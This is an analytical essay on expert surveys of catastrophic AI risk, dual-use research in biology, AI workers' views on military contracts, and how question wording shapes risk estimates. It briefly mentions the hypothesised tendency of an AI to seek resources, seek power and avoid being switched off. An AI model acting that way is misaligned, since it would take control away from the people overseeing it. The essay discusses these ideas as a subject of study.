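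The low estimates may have a selection problem too. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The sample is too small for precise percentages, but a result as low as 21% makes it hard to believe that most experts have weighed the standard arguments and rejected them.

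The AI Impacts data suggest the same, though not very strongly. In 2023 the median extinction estimate was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. (One table in the journal article shows a much bigger gap on the five-outcome question, where 71% of those who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome a probability over 10%, against 34% of those who had thought less. That can't be right as printed, because another table gives both groups a median of 5%.) Thinking about the risk may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more. Grace and colleagues say they can't separate these two explanations.

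In late 2025 a team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a *Delphi study*, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and see each other's reasoning between rounds. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that five of the risks stayed above 10% when the experts assumed cost-effective countermeasures.

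These numbers are similar to the AI Impacts median but refer to a different outcome. The Delphi study counted a million deaths, or a financial loss of $100 billion, as a catastrophe. One very destructive hurricane costs roughly that much money, and extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the million-death threshold. The panel included people from 37 countries and from academia, industry, government and civil society, which makes it useful for comparing AI risks with one another, but its results provide almost no information about the probability of extinction.

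### Did the questions produce the answers?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, and Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argue that the AI Impacts survey questions presuppose the danger and include no explanation of how AI would kill everyone. If so, the survey may have created some of the worry it measured, because people who had never considered extinction had to estimate its probability.

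Grace defends the result on the grounds that it is consistent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that everyone who finished the survey considered outcomes like extinction in two different ways, and that in 2023 all four versions of the question had medians of 5% or 10%, so no single phrase can be responsible for the result. But because all four versions mention extinction, their agreement can't rule out a bias that comes from raising the subject.

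The complaint about presupposition is strongest against the five-outcome question, which tells respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. The three extinction questions have no such instruction, and a researcher who thinks the idea is nonsense can answer 0%. The 2023 respondents were also not especially credulous: 55% of those who answered a question about it said that people's concerns about future AI risks come almost entirely or to a large extent from misunderstandings of AI research. Still, researchers who give a probability above 0% when asked about extinction might not have raised the subject unprompted. Portfolio mentions a different survey in which only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry in an open-ended question.

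Critics are mostly right that the survey questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction. The loss-of-control question describes a mechanism only in outline. In the 2023 survey, respondents also rated how likely it was that some advanced AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not. Power-seeking is central to a well-known argument that AI could cause extinction. A researcher can consistently doubt that AI will seek power and still see a 5% risk, but the survey results don't show what chain of events, if any, the 5% stands for. These numbers are better understood as a measure of how seriously researchers take the possibility than as the result of a calculation.

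### From estimates to acceptance

AI Impacts came closest to measuring acceptance when it asked researchers which global pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they didn't need to worry that a more reckless competitor would pull ahead. That year, 35% chose slower progress and 39% chose faster. In 2024, Portfolio reports, slower and faster each got 34%, while support for "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%.

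If 51% of researchers see at least a 10% risk of extinction, as in the 2024 answers, and only 34% prefer slower progress, then at least 17% see a risk that large and don't prefer slower progress. These researchers don't necessarily accept a 10% risk of extinction. Some may think that slowing down wouldn't reduce the risk, or that AI will prevent other disasters. Others may find 10% unacceptable but expect the danger to come from misuse, whatever the pace. And some of the 34% who prefer slower progress may be thinking about jobs or deepfakes rather than extinction.

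A newer poll used a more direct question about policy but a much weaker sample. In early October 2026, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Apparently describing the same poll, Sandle (2026) says in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development.

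Even a random sample of 103 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the poll can't establish that a majority of researchers want to slow or stop. It also can't show that opinion has shifted since 2024, because wanting to slow the most advanced systems is different from feeling most optimistic about a slower global pace. Almost half the respondents (48.5%) expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

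These answers don't show what researchers do about the risk themselves. In 2024, 72% wanted more work on AI safety, compared with 49% when Grace and colleagues asked the same question in 2016. But the question was about what *society* should prioritise, and a researcher can want that without changing their own work. Another set of questions came a little closer to measuring this. Respondents read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

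They may be complacent, or they may have a good reason to leave the problem to somebody else, since they also tended to think it was harder than other problems. To find out which, a survey would have to ask researchers whether the risk has ever changed what they work on, and why.

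## What do scientists and engineers say about research that could be misused, and what do they change?

AI Impacts asked AI researchers what society should do about the risk, while the US National Research Council asked biologists in 2007 whether the danger had ever changed their own work. The Council, the working arm of the National Academies, ran its survey with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, and published the results in *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009).

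The danger was bioterrorism, which is far less severe than extinction. Even a small attack would count, such as the one in 1984 when followers of an Indian guru contaminated salad bars in Oregon with *Salmonella* and made about 750 people ill. But the same scientists answered questions about both the risk and their own conduct, so we can compare the two.

### What the life scientists believed

AAAS emailed a questionnaire to 10,000 of its life-science members between August and October 2007. Of these, 1,570 (16%) completed it and another 384 answered part of it, for a total response rate of 20%. *Approach*, the National Research Council's methods chapter, reports that only about 24,000 of the society's 65,000 life scientists had given it an email address, so the rest could not be invited. AAAS also separated names from answers to protect anonymity, so nobody could compare respondents with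 non-respondents, as Grace and colleagues later did for AI researchers. The Council advised readers to treat the findings as hypotheses.

In the National Academies' *Results of the Survey*, respondents estimated the chance of bioterrorism within five years. Their average answers were 51% for an act somewhere in the world, 35% for one in the US, and 28% for one that dual-use research helps to bring about.

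The 28% figure overstates how worried most of the scientists were. The median was 10%, and the most common answer was 5%. Many people also answered 50%, perhaps to mean that they had no idea. Twenty-nine respondents gave an attack in the US a higher probability than an attack anywhere in the world, which is impossible, so at least some respondents can't have thought much about their estimates.

All three figures are also estimates of total risk, so they don't show how much danger any respondent saw in her own work.

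### What they said they had changed

The Council then asked whether respondents had changed how they conduct or manage research because somebody might misuse it for bioterrorism. Of the 1,744 who answered, 260 (15%) said they had.

In 2008, in *Education and Outreach in the Life Sciences*, Burkbank, Wijesinha Rose and colleagues asked staff at the US Department of Energy's national laboratories about nearly the same list of changes, but only over the previous two years. More than half of the 47 usable responses came from people who had attended the department's training on dual-use research.

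| Reported change | AAAS life scientists | National laboratory staff |
|---|---|---|
| Limited conversations about their research | 9% | 17% |
| Decided against a collaboration | 4% | 2% |
| Decided against a project or experiment | 4% | 4% |
| Decided against seeking funding | 3% | 2% |
| Left a research area altogether | 3% | 4% |
| Modified a conference presentation | 2% | 11% |
| Modified a manuscript | 2% | 9% |
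| Decided against presenting research | 2% | 2% |
| Decided against submitting a manuscript | 1% | 2% |
| Any of these | 15% | 23% |

The most common change in both groups was talking less about their research. This is easy to do, and scientists who fear that a rival will publish first do it anyway. Dropping a project is better evidence that concern about misuse affected conduct, and 69 of the AAAS members said they had done that.

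Most of the Council's committee had expected fewer changes. So had most of the 59 people, mainly life scientists, who took part in a show of hands at a biosecurity meeting in Budapest in March 2008. Nearly three-quarters of them guessed that fewer than ten scientists in the US had taken any action to protect worrying dual-use research.

Participation bias might have inflated the 15%. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with *select agents*, the dangerous microbes and toxins that the US government regulates, although the National Academies estimated that fewer than 10% of American life scientists could legally be working with them at the time. Some respondents may have been describing work from before the regulations, or may not have known what was on the list. But people who handle dangerous microbes may have been more interested in the survey, and 24% of them reported a change,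 compared with 11% of other respondents. If they had made up only a tenth of the sample, the overall figure would have been about 12%. Even if nobody who ignored the survey had changed anything, the 260 who reported a change would be 2.7% of the scientists with working email addresses. The Budapest guess was far too low unless a great many respondents misreported what they did.

It is hard to check whether scientists made the changes they reported, because the AAAS survey was anonymous and relied on their own accounts. The closest thing to a record comes from the American Society for Microbiology, whose 11 journals had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for dual-use concerns. Only four had changed as a result, and another two went unpublished because their authors would not give full details of their methods. Together, these six are about one manuscript in 2,700, whereas one AAAS respondent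 in 46 claimed to have modified a manuscript. Both figures could be right, since a scientist writes many papers and can cut a worrying paragraph before any journal sees it. Most of the changes in the table would leave no trace, unlike the public decisions about research on H5N1 bird flu and mirror-image bacteria.

Some respondents may also have been obeying the law. US rules barred citizens of certain countries from handling select agents, so a scientist who turned down a foreign collaborator might have had no choice. In an earlier survey, all 28 scientists who answered had dropped at least one project because of the new select-agent regulations. The Council asked specifically about changes made out of concern over misuse, but someone who gave up a project because of the paperwork could easily have reported that too.

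A change in behaviour does not necessarily make anyone safer. Ronald Atlas, who chaired the committee, said in the press statement *Survey samples life scientists' views on 'dual use' research and bioterrorism* (2009) that the changes might mean the profession was acting responsibly, or that some scientists were overreacting, for example by excluding foreigners from their laboratories.

### Why most of them changed nothing

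The simplest explanation for the 85% who changed nothing is that they thought their work was harmless. Only 16% of those doing research said it had dual-use potential. Of these, 38% had changed something, compared with 11% of those who said their research was not dual-use. These percentages imply that roughly nine in ten of the people who changed nothing had said their current research was not dual-use.

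Having an opportunity to act also seems to have mattered more than being worried. Scientists with dual-use projects gave almost the same estimates of the risk as everyone else, with each group's average within three percentage points of 28%, but they were about three and a half times as likely to have changed something. The true difference may be larger, because people who had already abandoned risky work would have described their current research as harmless. The Council compared the changes with respondents' fields and employers but not with their risk estimates, so we don't know whether, among scientists doing similar research, the more worried ones were more likely to act.

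Burkbank and colleagues distinguished more clearly between having a reason to act and acting, though with very small numbers. They asked scientists who had reviewed manuscripts for journals whether they had ever seen one that could threaten national security. Of 41 reviewers, 38 had not, so we can't infer anything about their principles from the fact that they raised no concerns. The other three had, and none of them contacted the editor. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but they were the only reviewers in that survey who had a chance to act on such a concern.

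In the AAAS survey, 62% of the scientists who called their own research dual-use, about 130 people, had changed nothing. Many of them may have been right, because "dual-use" is a very broad label, and a scientist can decide that a project's benefits justify a remote chance of misuse, or have designed it carefully from the beginning. A narrower question covered seven types of experiment that a US advisory board had singled out for possible special review, such as making a microbe more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Of the 82 respondents who said their work included at least one of these, two-thirds had changed nothing, and 30% said their research wasn't dual-use. The Council suspected that some people had skipped the question's long technical introduction, but scientists' opinions of their own work still don't look like a reliable guide to which work is dangerous.

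### How often they think about it

A scientist who has never considered how somebody could misuse her research will probably call it harmless. *Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) reports an early 2022 survey on how often scientists consider possible misuse. The researchers surveyed life scientists at one prestigious American university, all of whom manipulated DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. Just over half of the 347 people contacted responded, and the researchers kept 127 responses after removing those from people who rushed or failed attention checks.

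Most participants answered questions about one of three dangers, chosen at random: a laboratory accident, deliberate misuse of the laboratory's materials, or the release of information that others could use to cause harm. Greene and colleagues asked how often participants considered this danger in their own laboratory's work and how often a typical scientist in the field *should* consider it. They used each person's second answer as a standard for the first.

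Most participants considered the risks less often than they thought a typical scientist should. Across the three dangers, 17 of 84 met their own standard, including 8 of 19 faculty members and 9 of 65 students, postdoctoral researchers and staff. The share was lowest for deliberate misuse, at 2 of 31. Non-faculty most often answered that they never or almost never thought about misuse or the release of dangerous information.

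Yet 82% of those asked about misuse agreed at least slightly that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it, and 93% said the same about releasing information. Only 13% had received any training on misuse and 7% on releasing information, whereas 70% had been trained to prevent accidents.

This is the best evidence that researchers' concern about misuse doesn't change what they do, but it has limits. There were fewer than 40 participants for each danger. The comparison also relies entirely on self-reports, so the gap would look too small if participants exaggerated their own diligence, and too large if they gave virtuous answers about what scientists should do. And thinking about misuse once a year may be enough in a laboratory that works only with harmless bacteria. Of the 91 participants who rated their laboratory's potential for harm, 71 said it was small or nonexistent.

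Scientists who judge their work harmless may be right, but many of them had hardly considered whether it could do harm. Greene and colleagues point out that research can produce dangerous information without involving a dangerous microbe, as computer models of viruses might. Scientists change nothing because they judge their work harmless, and some reach that judgment because they haven't thought about the risks, so the two explanations overlap.

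Incentives probably contribute too. Most participants said that career pressures discourage scientists from spending time on these risks, and only seven thought they encourage it. Participants also expected dangerous information to be harder to deal with later in a project. On a five-point scale, they rated the burden at 2.4 on average when designing a study and 3.3 when writing it up, perhaps because by then researchers have spent years on the work and need the paper for job applications. This fits the AAAS results, in which more scientists had dropped a project than had withheld a manuscript.

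Surveys that cover *gain-of-function research*, which makes a pathogen more transmissible or dangerous, can also go to the people who oversee it. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* reports a 2024 survey of biosafety professionals about policy on dual-use research and on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. About half of the 1,096 recipients responded. Biosafety staff see what scientists propose to do, so they could provide an outside check on what scientists say they do, although their ratings of how well a policy works are also opinions.

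### Who they wanted to be in charge

The AAAS respondents mostly wanted scientists to police themselves. The National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations* lists their support for 18 possible measures, and support falls steeply as control moves away from the scientist. Most (87%) thought a project's lead scientist should make the first assessment of its potential for misuse, 82% supported codes of conduct from professional societies, and 57% supported journal policies on dual-use research. Fewer wanted tighter restrictions on access to dangerous agents (47%), more federal oversight (26%), or restrictions on publishing (21%).

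Scientists with dual-use projects were slightly less supportive of federal oversight than their colleagues, but they don't oppose all regulation. In a separate 2008 survey of 201 researchers at federally funded research centres, the legal scholar Victoria Sutton found that 93% agreed the government should regulate select agents.

Two-thirds of respondents didn't know whether any society they belonged to had a code that covered dual-use research. Of those who said one did, 85 named the AAAS, which had no code of conduct for its members.

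Self-policing is the most popular form of oversight, but it depends on scientists noticing when their own work is risky. The 2022 results suggest that many rarely check, so it may be the form of oversight they are least prepared to carry out.

### What AI researchers said they would do about weapons

AI researchers have answered similar questions about military work, though mostly about what they would do in the future. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, the machine-learning conferences that AI Impacts also recruited from (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of the 3,030 researchers they emailed, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

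Their answers depended heavily on the type of work. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, while only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to work on autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

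So even when describing what they would do, far more people strongly objected than said they would put their jobs at risk, though some may have thought that resigning would achieve nothing. The 31% also combines resigning with threatening to resign, which are very different actions. A threat can end with a manager promising to look into the concern, while someone who resigns loses their salary.

These predictions are also open to hypothetical bias. The AAAS members may have misremembered what they did or described it too favorably, but they were reporting past actions and didn't have to guess how they would behave under pressure.

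Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, asked industry staff about working for the Pentagon. The study came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at US companies in spring 2020, and 160 (4%) responded. Leaving national defence and security out of the invitation made no discernible difference to the response rate. That is mildly reassuring, but because 96% didn't respond, the study's exact percentages are unreliable.

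In a survey by Aiken and colleagues, about 38% of respondents felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, nearly 40% were neutral, and fewer than a quarter felt negative. The survey also included an experiment in which each respondent read about one imaginary contract, chosen at random, that their employer might bid for. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it. Of the 19 who read about augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle, 42% were willing.

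CSET later compared these results with another survey and concluded that in both, most technology professionals were comfortable with defence projects and willing to work on them. For its own survey, that is true only if neutral respondents are counted as comfortable, or if answers about weather forecasting and battlefield headsets are averaged together. Willingness to do such work also doesn't imply approval of it. Just under half of those asked about its benefits chose the chance to influence the Pentagon.

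The respondents also said what they would do if their employer bid for the contract they had read about. Across all the contracts, 36% would express interest in joining the project, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid working on it. Avoiding the project was the most common response to the battlefield contracts. Like the biologists who talked less about their research, these engineers mostly chose a quiet response that would have few consequences for them.

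### What staff did when the contracts came

Both surveys followed real disputes. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to detect and classify objects in images. Google won an 18-month contract to work on it. Zhang and colleagues report that in 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's involvement. According to Aiken and colleagues, several resigned. Google then announced it would not renew the contract.

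Microsoft employees had less success. In 2018, the company said it would bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing project, and some employees called on it to withdraw. Microsoft bid anyway and won the contract in October 2019.

Comparing Google's "several" resignations with the 31% in the survey is not a fair test of whether researchers act on what they say. Maven was an image-recognition project and not an autonomous weapon, many of the people surveyed had never worked at Google, and no one counted how many employees threatened to leave. The low number of resignations also doesn't show that the remaining employees accepted the work. Thousands of them stayed and objected under their own names, which is riskier than answering an anonymous survey, and the company changed course.

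## How much does the wording of a question change an expert's answer?

Most of the evidence about how researchers see catastrophic risk comes from surveys, so the wording of the questions matters. Wording can affect both how much risk people say they would take and how large they say the risk is.

### The disease problem

The standard example of a framing effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. These two psychologists asked 152 students to imagine that the US was preparing for an unusual disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes:

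- Programme A would save 200 people.
- Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

Most (72%) chose A. Another 155 students read the same story with different descriptions of the programmes:

- Under programme C, 400 people would die.
- Under programme D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

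Only 22% chose C, even though it is the same programme as A, because if 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die. B and D are also the same gamble, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. No student saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose the value people put on a gain or loss is the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people is then worth about 14, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 8, so people prefer the certain option. When the question describes deaths instead, the starting point is nobody dying. The certain death of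 400 people then feels like a loss of 20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths feels like a loss of about 16, so people prefer the gamble.

Some students may have understood "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make A better than C. That could explain part of the shift, but other examples don't depend on it. In one, most people preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. Tversky and Kahneman then described the same choice in two stages: there was a 10% chance that a particular virus carried the disease, and if it did, the choice was between 75 certain deaths and an 80% chance of 100 deaths. This time most people chose the 80% gamble. They seem to have treated the 75 deaths as certain and forgotten the 90% chance that no one would die.

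Questions about AI often have the same two stages. AI Impacts, for example, told researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Researchers might well give a different limit on acceptable extinction risk when asked about the risk "if AGI is built" than when asked about the overall risk, even if the two questions describe the same situation.

### Does expertise protect people?

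Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in the disease problem among university faculty and physicians. The best-known test with experts is by McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with various chronic conditions to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some participants read how many patients out of 100 survive, and others read how many die:

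| | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports a study in which people chose between radiation and surgery, which is more dangerous at first but gives a better chance of living five years. Of those who read survival figures, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read mortality figures. Radiation's advantage apparently sounds more impressive as a cut in the immediate risk of death from 10% to zero than as a rise in survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was at least as large among experienced physicians and business students with statistical training as among patients.

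McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery was more popular when they named the treatments than when they didn't. That isn't necessarily a bias, since a physician who sees the word "surgery" can draw on what she knows about it, whereas she learns nothing new from reading "10 die" instead of "90 live".

The choice was mostly about values, which may be why medical training didn't protect physicians from the effect of wording. A physician knows what surgery does to a lung, but that knowledge doesn't determine how to weigh a risk of dying this week against a better chance of being alive in five years. Deciding how much extinction risk to accept requires the same kind of weighing, so knowing a lot about AI may not make a researcher's answer any less sensitive to wording.

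Professional experience might strengthen framing effects. Reyna and colleagues (2014), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, gave intelligence agents, college students and other adults 30 problems similar to the disease problem. The agents' choices depended more on the wording than the students' did, and the agents were more confident in their choices. Reyna's explanation is that experienced people rely more on the gist of a problem. The gist of the first disease problem is "save some people or perhaps save nobody", and that of the second is "some people die or perhaps nobody dies". These favour opposite choices even though the numbers match. A single study of one profession can't show that experts in general are more susceptible to framing, but it is a reason not to assume they are less susceptible.

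AI researchers' forecasts about their own field also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. They asked others how likely it was by certain dates, then used the answers to estimate when the chance would reach 50%. The estimate was 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second.

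A larger gap appeared between answers about tasks and answers about occupations. Researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the dates should be close together. The occupation question came after several questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, so respondents may have been thinking about practical difficulties that they wouldn't consider when asked about tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap.

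### A part that seems likelier than the whole

The disease and cancer problems supply the probabilities and ask people to choose. Surveys about extinction ask for the probability itself, and wording affects those answers too. The fuller results of the three extinction questions in the 2023 AI Impacts survey show how much:

| Cause and deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
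| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The first probability must be at least as high as the second, but its median is lower. The first question covers every case in which AI advances cause human extinction. That includes extinction because humanity can't control advanced AI, which is the subject of the second question, as well as other cases, such as a war fought with AI weapons that work exactly as intended.

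The answers to the two questions differ less than the doubling of the median suggests, because they bunch at round numbers, as they did when the median doubled between 2023 and 2024. About 53 in 100 respondents to the general question gave an answer below 10%, compared with about 49 in 100 on the loss-of-control question. That share falls from just above half to just below half, so the median jumps from 5% to 10%.

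The narrower question, about loss of control, probably produces somewhat higher answers. A gap of four percentage points could be chance in groups of this size, but the mean is also 3.2 points higher for that question, and rounding doesn't explain that. Judging by how widely the answers varied, chance alone would produce a difference in means that large less than one time in 50. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with means of 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for AI advances in general.

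Mentioning a cause may have raised estimates by making the outcome easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have misread the question. They could have taken "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction" to mean that the inability is a given, and judged only how likely extinction would be as a result. That probability can be higher than the overall risk without any inconsistency. The effect is modest, since the higher mean is 1.2 times the lower one.

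Adding a 100-year limit also had little effect. The mean was slightly lower, as it should be, and the median was the same. Perhaps researchers think nearly all the risk falls within the next century, or perhaps they hardly noticed the limit.

### From one in 50 to one in 30 million

A far larger change came from an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of various catastrophes, and it asked several hundred members of the public the same questions. The public's median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

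The institute then asked the same people again in a different format. It showed them about ten events with known probabilities, many of them tiny, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked them to fill in the X in a "1 in X" chance of extinction. The median for extinction from any cause was one in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than before. For extinction caused by AI, it was one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave these results in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

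With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a chance of one in 30 million means about 270. A government would treat AI as an emergency if it believed the first estimate, but would give other problems priority if it believed the second.

The experiment changed both the odds format and the list of examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more worrying than "5%", so someone expressing the same level of worry might give a smaller probability in odds than in percentages. Percentages are also awkward for very small risks. One in 30 million is 0.0000033%, and someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible may just write 1%.

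The examples also affected people's answers. When the institute removed the least likely ones from the list, several people gave the lowest probability that was left. The low numbers are no more trustworthy than the high ones, because these people may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. In that case, their answers depended on which examples the institute included.

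Karger illustrates the same problem with percentages using an exchange between a journalist and Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. The journalist asked for her probability that AI will cause human extinction, and Khan said she had to be an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she said it was not zero, maybe 15%. Her optimism suggests little concern, but 15% is higher than the median AI researcher's estimate.

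By September 2024, the institute had not tested whether experts' or superforecasters' estimates would fall in the same way. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be less susceptible because they are used to working with numbers. They also note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, so more thought about the subject doesn't seem to push estimates down. That is some reassurance, but thinking about AI risk is not the same as practising with one-in-a-million events, and the physicians and statistically trained students in the cancer study were used to numbers too. Even if experts were a thousand times less affected than the public, their estimates would still fall by a factor of 600.

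### What researchers say when nobody mentions extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute also points out, in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, that asking about a very unlikely event can change how people see it. People usually treat such events as if they were impossible, but give them too much weight when asked about them.

A University College London survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" They answered in their own words, and the question did not prompt them to think of extinction. Karanam, who did most of the sorting of answers by hand, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% of 3,718 respondents mentioned existential risk. More mentioned malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

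Karanam presents this as a correction to media hype about extinction. It does show that extinction isn't the first thing most AI researchers think of. However, the 3.4% figure is low partly because the answers were split among about 50 categories, and even the most common one got barely a tenth of them. Several other categories overlap with existential risk, including alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these four to the 3.4% gives 12%. The true combined share is probably somewhat lower, because the percentages for all the categories add up to well over 100%, so some answers were counted more than once.

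The result also doesn't conflict with a median extinction estimate of 10%, like the one in the latest AI Impacts survey. Suppose a researcher is almost certain that AI will flood the internet with misinformation and thinks it has a 10% chance of causing extinction. If asked what worries her most, she may well say misinformation, because it is already happening and she sees it every day. If every AI researcher gave the same answers, the median estimate would be 10% and nobody would name extinction as their main worry.

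Researchers are much more likely to express a concern when the question names it. In 2023 Grace and colleagues showed 1,345 researchers a list of 11 scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved. For the spread of false information, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and more than 30% did so for a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe. In the London survey, where respondents had to raise concerns unprompted, only 8.8% mentioned misinformation and 3.4% mentioned extinction. Those low shares don't prove that researchers are relaxed about either risk.

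We have to ask researchers about extinction directly to learn how likely they think it is. But the open question, which doesn't mention extinction, may be a better guide to what is on their minds when they choose a project, since nobody mentions extinction to them then either. Similarly, the biologists told Greene and colleagues that they had a responsibility to consider misuse, but they almost never considered it at work.

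### Which comparisons survive

Comparisons over time are fairly safe if the wording stays the same. The mean answer to the general extinction question was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, so any bias from the wording probably affected both years about equally. The share of respondents who answer above a given probability is also a steadier measure than the median.

The order of researchers' worries seems to stay the same even after a larger change to the question, such as asking them to rate a list instead of writing their own answers. Misinformation ranked well above catastrophe from uncontrolled AI in both formats.

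Comparisons between groups are reasonable when everyone answers the same question in the same format. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that specialists in the 2022 tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. Both groups answered in percentages, so the format alone can't explain the gap. But a different format might affect some groups more than others. The public put the risk of extinction from AI at 2%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters. If both groups were asked for odds instead and the superforecasters kept their estimate, the public's estimate would go from about five times theirs to less than a 100,000th of it.

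Answers also depend on the outcome specified, though asking about a different outcome is more than a change of wording. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters gave a lower probability of extinction than experts but a higher probability of this much smaller disaster, so they are not simply less worried about AI.

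The same survey suggests that people may give more consistent answers when they are asked about both a whole risk and one part of it. Experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population by 2100, assuming rapid progress in AI. The medians were 15% for a catastrophe from any cause and 10% for one related to AI, which are consistent because the total risk can't be lower than the risk from AI alone. AI Impacts asked one group about the whole risk and another about the part, so no respondent could notice a conflict.

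The size of the estimate is the least reliable part of any of these results, but people need it to compare an estimate with an acceptance threshold. In 2023, the median AI researcher's estimate was almost exactly at the 4.9% limit of Jones's cautious planner under one wording and twice that limit under another. The public's estimate was less than half the limit when given as a percentage and less than a millionth of it when given as odds.

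## Do people judge a concrete catastrophe differently from an abstract one?

AI researchers answer survey questions about "human extinction", usually with little or no description of how it would happen, as van Erven complains. At work they make specific decisions, such as whether to train a model or publish a method. If people judge a general catastrophe differently from a specific one, a researcher could give a frightening answer in a survey and then make a decision at work without worrying or noticing any conflict.

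Psychologists have suggested several reasons why people might do this, and some have much better evidence behind them than others.

### Distant events and practical details

According to *construal-level theory*, people think about distant things in general terms and about near things in practical detail. A year before a friend's wedding, we might think about love and celebration, but by the day before, we think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. Events can be distant because they are far away in time or space, happen to someone unlike us, or probably won't happen.

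The theory also applies to choices. *More Expensive, More Attractive?* describes an experiment in which the appeal of a restaurant visit depended more on food quality, and less on how easy the restaurant was to reach, when the visit was further in the future. People would therefore base distant choices on principle and near ones on feasibility.

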